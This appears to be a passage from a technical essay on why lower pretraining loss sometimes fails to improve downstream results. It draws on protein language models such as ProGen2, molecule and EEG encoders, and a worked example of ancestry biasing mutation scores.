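*ProGen2* (2022) tested how well a family of next-token protein models could predict the effects of mutations by scoring whole sequences by their likelihood. Larger models had lower perplexity, but predictions were best at 764 million parameters and got worse at the two larger sizes. This reversal applies to the average over one group of experiments, and *ProGen2* notes that larger models may still have advantages in certain cases.

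A likely explanation is that natural sequences reflect ancestry as well as function. Suppose that at some position, 90% of natural proteins have amino acid a, 1% have b and 9% have c. Mutating a to b is harmless, but few of the sequenced species happen to carry b. Amino acid c would normally damage the protein, but it is common in one heavily sequenced group of species, where other changes in the protein compensate. The table compares two invented models.

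| Model | p(a), p(b), p(c) | Loss (bits) | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.90, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.52 | −6.5 | −3.3 |
| Cruder | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.79 | −1.8 | −2.8 |

The perfect model has the lower loss but ranks the damaging mutation above the harmless one. The cruder model ranks them correctly because it has learned which amino acids are chemically similar but not which species are common in the database.

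This kind of failure is weak evidence about encoders with trained heads. The score comes directly from the output layer, with no step that removes the irrelevant effect of ancestry. A head trained on laboratory measurements could learn to ignore ancestry if the representation also contains information about function.

*Structure-Aligned Protein Language Model* (2025) uses trained heads in this way, fine-tuning encoders on measurements of how brightly a protein glows, how well it binds and how stable it is. In those tests, the AMPLIFY models performed about as well as ESM2 models almost twice their size, a result the paper links to the choice of pretraining proteins. ProGen2's likelihood scores don't show whether its larger models would also do worse with a trained head.

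### Which explanations the experiments test

Repeated data can't have started the decline in the molecule encoder's performance, which peaked during the first epoch, before training had reused any molecule. Repetition may have made the decline worse later. Kakati's image encoders also declined when every epoch used new images.

The EEG runs repeated their recordings up to 50 times, and the LaBraM team's experiments with smaller datasets provide a rough test of whether such repetition lowers fine-tuned accuracy. Ten epochs on a full collection involve about as many updates as 50 epochs on a fifth of it, but the second run repeats each recording five times as often. The small Molecule encoder reached 55.5% accuracy with the full collection and 56.4% with a fifth of it, while the 46-million-parameter Atom encoder reached 58.0% and 55.3%. These results give no consistent sign that repetition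 lowers accuracy, though the comparison isn't clean because the learning rate had finished falling only in the runs on a fifth of the data.

Having few labels could also matter, because a head trained on few examples may depend more on how the encoder arranges its information. The molecule results partly fit this explanation. When training time varied, the fine-tuning correlation was negative on all 12 tasks outside quantum chemistry, which have between 641 and about 41,000 labelled molecules. Among the quantum chemistry tasks, it was negative on nine of the 12 with about 22,000 molecules and on five of the 12 with about 134,000.

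But the type of task changes along with the number of labels, and four of the last five tasks predict closely related energies. Sagawa and Kojima compared the correlations with dataset size and several other statistics and saw no clear trend. The EEG experiments can't test this explanation because their limit was always 40 training examples per person and class. A proper test would vary the number of labels for the same task.

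Sagawa and Kojima suggest that long training makes an encoder too specialised in masked prediction. If this mainly makes information harder for a linear head to read, fine-tuning should undo much of the damage. The small Molecule encoder fits that prediction up to 40 epochs, since its fine-tuned accuracy rose while its probe accuracy fell. The molecule results don't fit it as well, because in their table the fine-tuned scores reversed on even more tasks than the probe scores. Testing earlier layers, as Hong did with images, would help settle this, but the molecule heads received only the final layer.

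*LaBraM at Scale* instead proposes a limit on capacity, so that an encoder of a given size can benefit from only so much data. A curve fitted to 12 fine-tuned scores peaks at about 22,000 hours of recordings for an encoder with 5.8 million parameters and 40,000 hours for one with 46 million. However, the curve has six fitted parameters, the team restricted where the second peak could fall, and runs with more data also had more updates. The declines within a run happened while the amount of data stayed the same, so a limit on data can't fully explain them.

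None of these experiments tests whether nuisance information dominates the loss, although that is the most natural explanation for the protein results. Ball and colleagues proposed something similar for clouds in satellite data. Testing this would require removing a known nuisance from the training target and checking whether the loss then tracks performance more closely. Tian and colleagues came closest with their videos of moving digits, where they could choose exactly what the two views shared. With proteins or EEG, researchers would first have to identify the nuisance information.
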